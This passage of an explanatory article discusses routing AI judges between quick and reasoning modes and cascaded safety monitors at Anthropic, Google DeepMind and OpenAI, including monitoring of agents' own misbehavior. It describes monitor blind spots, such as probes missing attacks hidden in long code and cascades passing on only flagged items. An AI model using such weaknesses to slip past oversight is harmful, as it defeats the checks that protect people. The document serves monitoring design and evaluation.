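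Zhang and colleagues tested the two safeguards separately. When the new items took less compute to reason about than the training items, every router stayed within budget, and the version with extra weight on wrong verdicts was the most accurate. When the new items took more compute, the version with extra weight on compute-heavy examples consistently stayed within budget but lost some accuracy. Both safeguards only reweight training examples, so they can't prepare the router for kinds of items missing from the training data.

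On items like those in its training data, RACER was at least as accurate as always reasoning, and often more accurate, at about half the cost. The paper also compares RACER with three other routers on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, with a budget of 4. Each cell gives the router's accuracy and its actual cost.

| Judge's parameters | RACER | M-IRT | RouteLLM-MF | RouterBench-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
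| 1.7 billion | 72.2% (cost 3.6) | 71.6% (cost 3.4) | 69.4% (cost 3.8) | 71.3% (cost 2.6) |
| 4 billion | 85.8% (cost 3.4) | 84.3% (cost 2.7) | 84.7% (cost 3.4) | 84.1% (cost 2.5) |
| 8 billion | 90.0% (cost 3.9) | 88.9% (cost 3.4) | 88.2% (cost 4.1) | 86.8% (cost 2.6) |

RACER beat the best of the others by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Some of that lead may come from using more of the budget than RouterBench-KNN and M-IRT did. RouteLLM-MF is the fairest comparison because it used at least as much as RACER at every size, and RACER was still 1.1 to 2.8 points more accurate. In another test with the 4-billion-parameter judge, raising the budget from 2 to 3 increased RACER's accuracy from 85.5% to 86.7%, but raising it to 4 brought no further gain.

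RACER counts every wrong verdict equally. That suits a judge comparing answers, but a monitor's operator may care much more about a missed attack than a false alarm. Using it for monitoring would require a different measure of success, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

### Two-stage monitoring in deployment

RACER chooses before either mode has given a verdict. AI companies usually arrange their monitors as a cascade instead, in which a cheap screen judges everything and passes on only some of it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) expresses the goal as minimizing

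error rate + c · (share of items passed on)

where c is the cost of using the second model, on the same scale as errors. In the example above, passing on the hard items pays only if c is below 0.20, because that is how much accuracy the slow judge adds.

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. The oldest checks the user's message and Claude's reply separately. The second, the exchange classifier, reads them together, so it can detect, for example, that "food flavorings" is code for dangerous chemicals. The third puts a classifier about a third of the size in front of an exchange classifier. The fourth, the production system, starts with a probe that reads activations Claude already computes, so it adds almost no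 computation.

| Design | Computation (oldest = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it sends suspicious exchanges to the second stage instead of refusing them. The small classifier originally used in the first stage passed on about 10% of exchanges. It uses a third as much compute per exchange as the large one but runs on every exchange, so it accounts for about 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10) = 77% of the total compute. Replacing it with a probe therefore saved much more compute than passing on fewer exchanges could have. The probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system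 refuses 0.05%.

Anthropic says that the production system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for its 2025 predecessor, and that refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. Not all of these improvements come from the cascade. The newer version of the old design in the table already refused only 0.073% of harmless queries. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4 when the team added the small classifier, but a factor of 3 of that came from updating the large classifier. The robustness figures also rest on few cases. Testers found one serious weakness in the production system in 198,000 attempts, and would have found about two at the previous design's rate.

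The second stage here is a larger classifier that outputs a score, not a model that reasons in words. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifier that checked replies in the 2025 system wrote no text. These results support using a screen that takes little compute, but they don't show that the stronger stage needs to reason.

In Google DeepMind's version, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks. It classifies low-scoring prompts as harmless and high-scoring prompts as harmful, and sends only those in between to a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Flash 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper also reports that a cascade could beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges mostly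 overlap, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy.

Passing more than the best share of prompts to Flash made the cascade less accurate, because Flash then overruled the probe on cases the probe had been getting right. The invented example shows the same pattern, with the more expensive judge doing worse on easy items. The team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a company with other priorities would choose different thresholds.

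OpenAI used a two-stage monitor for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then judged whether the replies were dangerous. The classifier found 96.0% of the biology conversations, and 73.7% of those it picked out were about biology. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous ones, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. OpenAI favored recall, accepting that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses. The share of correct flags depends on the mix of cases, so these figures don't give the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

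OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, in which the first stage also includes classifiers that read the model's activations. In some higher-risk uses, these classifiers can pause a reply while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

To catch misbehavior by the model itself, OpenAI spends more compute. Another monitor reviews the agent's chain of thought and actions in nearly all work that involves tools, at what OpenAI calls "significant compute cost". The monitor runs alongside the agent to avoid slowing it down and can pause or end a conversation. But OpenAI warns that it may miss misbehavior or act only after the harm is done.

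### What the first stage never passes on

In a cascade, the strong classifier receives only the items that the quick screen flags (*Exstill*, 2026). If the screen catches a share R₁ of harmful items and the second stage catches a share R₂ of those, the system catches R₁ · R₂ of all harmful items. With R₁ = 80% and R₂ = 95%, it catches 76%, and even with a perfect second stage it would catch only 80%.

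A screen can also fail suddenly when its inputs change. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then hid attacks in long stretches of computer code. One common kind of probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. A simpler kind missed 14% and 99%. Flash, reading the same prompts, missed 9% and 6%. A cascade built on either probe could have kept most of the long attacks from reaching Flash, and its ordinary statistics would not have shown this. Better probe designs, also trained without long prompts, missed 3% to 5% of long attacks.

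Reviewers can check the screen by examining a random sample of the items it cleared, but even a large sample can't rule out a low rate of harmful items. If they examine 10,000 cleared items and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the 95% confidence limit), or 300 harmful items in a million. Planting known attacks in the traffic tests the screen more efficiently, but only for attacks that someone has thought of.

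### Uncertain, difficult and serious are different things

A cascade usually sends the items its first judge is unsure about to the next judge. This only works if the first judge's confidence is informative, and Chegini and colleagues showed that it often isn't after a chain of thought. A service that uses confidence to decide which cases need a person should therefore take the score before any reasoning. Scores taken without reasoning can also be confidently wrong, as the probes' scores were on long prompts.

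Low confidence also doesn't mean reasoning will help. When the record lacks the deciding fact, such as whether a user agreed to a deletion, it would be better to ask the user. RACER avoids part of this problem because it learns from cases where the two modes gave different results, rather than from how unsure the quick judge was.

Disagreement between different kinds of monitor might be a better warning sign. Cunningham and colleagues found that the rankings from a probe and an external classifier were less similar than those from two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. Their production system averages the two scores for the exchanges it escalates. They did not test whether disagreement is a good basis for routing.

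Rare and serious cases cause the most trouble, because hidden misconduct can look like ordinary work and a router may label it easy. Suppose one "easy" item in 10,000 is serious misconduct, which the quick judge catches 20% of the time and the slow judge 60%. If missing one does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors, reasoning saves the equivalent of 0.0001 × 0.40 × 1,000 = 0.04 errors per easy item. That is twice the 0.02 errors it adds on ordinary easy items, so reasoning about every easy item is worthwhile if it doesn't take too much computation.

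A normal accuracy test would miss this, since 1,000 easy items would probably contain no serious misconduct. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company might choose a cascade for routine misuse and still pay to monitor nearly everything its agents do. The argument depends on the slow judge being better at catching misconduct. If reasoning leads it to find excuses for the agent, the extra spending would make monitoring worse.

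### The value of a written explanation

Another argument for reasoning about every item is that it leaves a record. Zhang and colleagues note that explanations make it easier to analyze a judge's errors. Anthropic's engineers, for example, could not have learned from a score of 0.3 alone that their coding monitor tended to misjudge consent rather than overlook danger. Explanations can also help users. In some OpenAI products, when the monitor pauses a conversation, the user can read an explanation and decide whether it is safe to resume.

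An explanation may be post-hoc, as the experiments on moderation models suggested but did not prove, so it does not reliably show how the model decided. A judge that prefers confident writing might explain its choice entirely in terms of accuracy, and an auditor who read a thousand such explanations would not discover the bias.

Even a post-hoc explanation can contain claims worth checking. If a monitor writes that the user never approved a deletion, a reviewer can look for the approval in the record, whether or not that claim caused the verdict. An operator can test whether it did by adding a clear approval to the user's message and running the monitor again. If the monitor still blocks the deletion, giving the same reason, the explanation was not a good account of the decision.

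None of this requires reasoning before every verdict. A service can take the score first and ask for an explanation afterward, as the work on search rerankers suggested. It can limit explanations to flagged items and a random sample of the rest, which is needed because explanations of flagged items don't show what the monitor missed. If Anthropic's production system explained the 5.5% of traffic its probe escalates and another 1% chosen at random, it would write explanations for about one exchange in 15. The case for always reasoning is stronger where the law or the service's own rules require a reason for every decision, or where reasoning improves the verdicts.

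### What to measure before choosing

The most useful test is to run both modes on the same few thousand reliably labeled items from the service's own traffic and count, for each kind of item, how many verdicts reasoning corrects and how many it spoils. If reasoning corrects 20 verdicts out of 1,000 and spoils 40, the net loss is 20, with a margin of error of about 15 either way. A test with only 100 items could not detect a 2% loss. Running the same mode twice shows how many verdicts change by chance.

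A monitor should be judged by its recall at the false positive rate the service can tolerate, rather than by its accuracy. The operator should set the threshold on one set of items and measure recall on another, both for each stage and for the whole cascade. Measuring the whole cascade requires harmful examples collected independently of the first stage, including long, disguised and unfamiliar ones. If the second stage is tested only on items the first stage flagged, the results will leave out every harmful item the first stage missed.

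Estimates of the compute a monitor uses should include reading the prompt as well as writing the reasoning. Delay is a separate concern. A monitor that takes ten seconds per judgment can review a finished task, but having it approve each of 200 commands would add more than half an hour.

A router also has to beat simpler options. One is to turn reasoning on at random for the same share of items, which shows whether any gain comes from the router's selection or just from more reasoning. Another is to average the direct and reasoned scores on every item, where running both modes is practical. The operator should repeat these comparisons whenever the judge, the agent it watches or the traffic changes, and keep sending a small random share of items through both modes to get fresh results for comparison.
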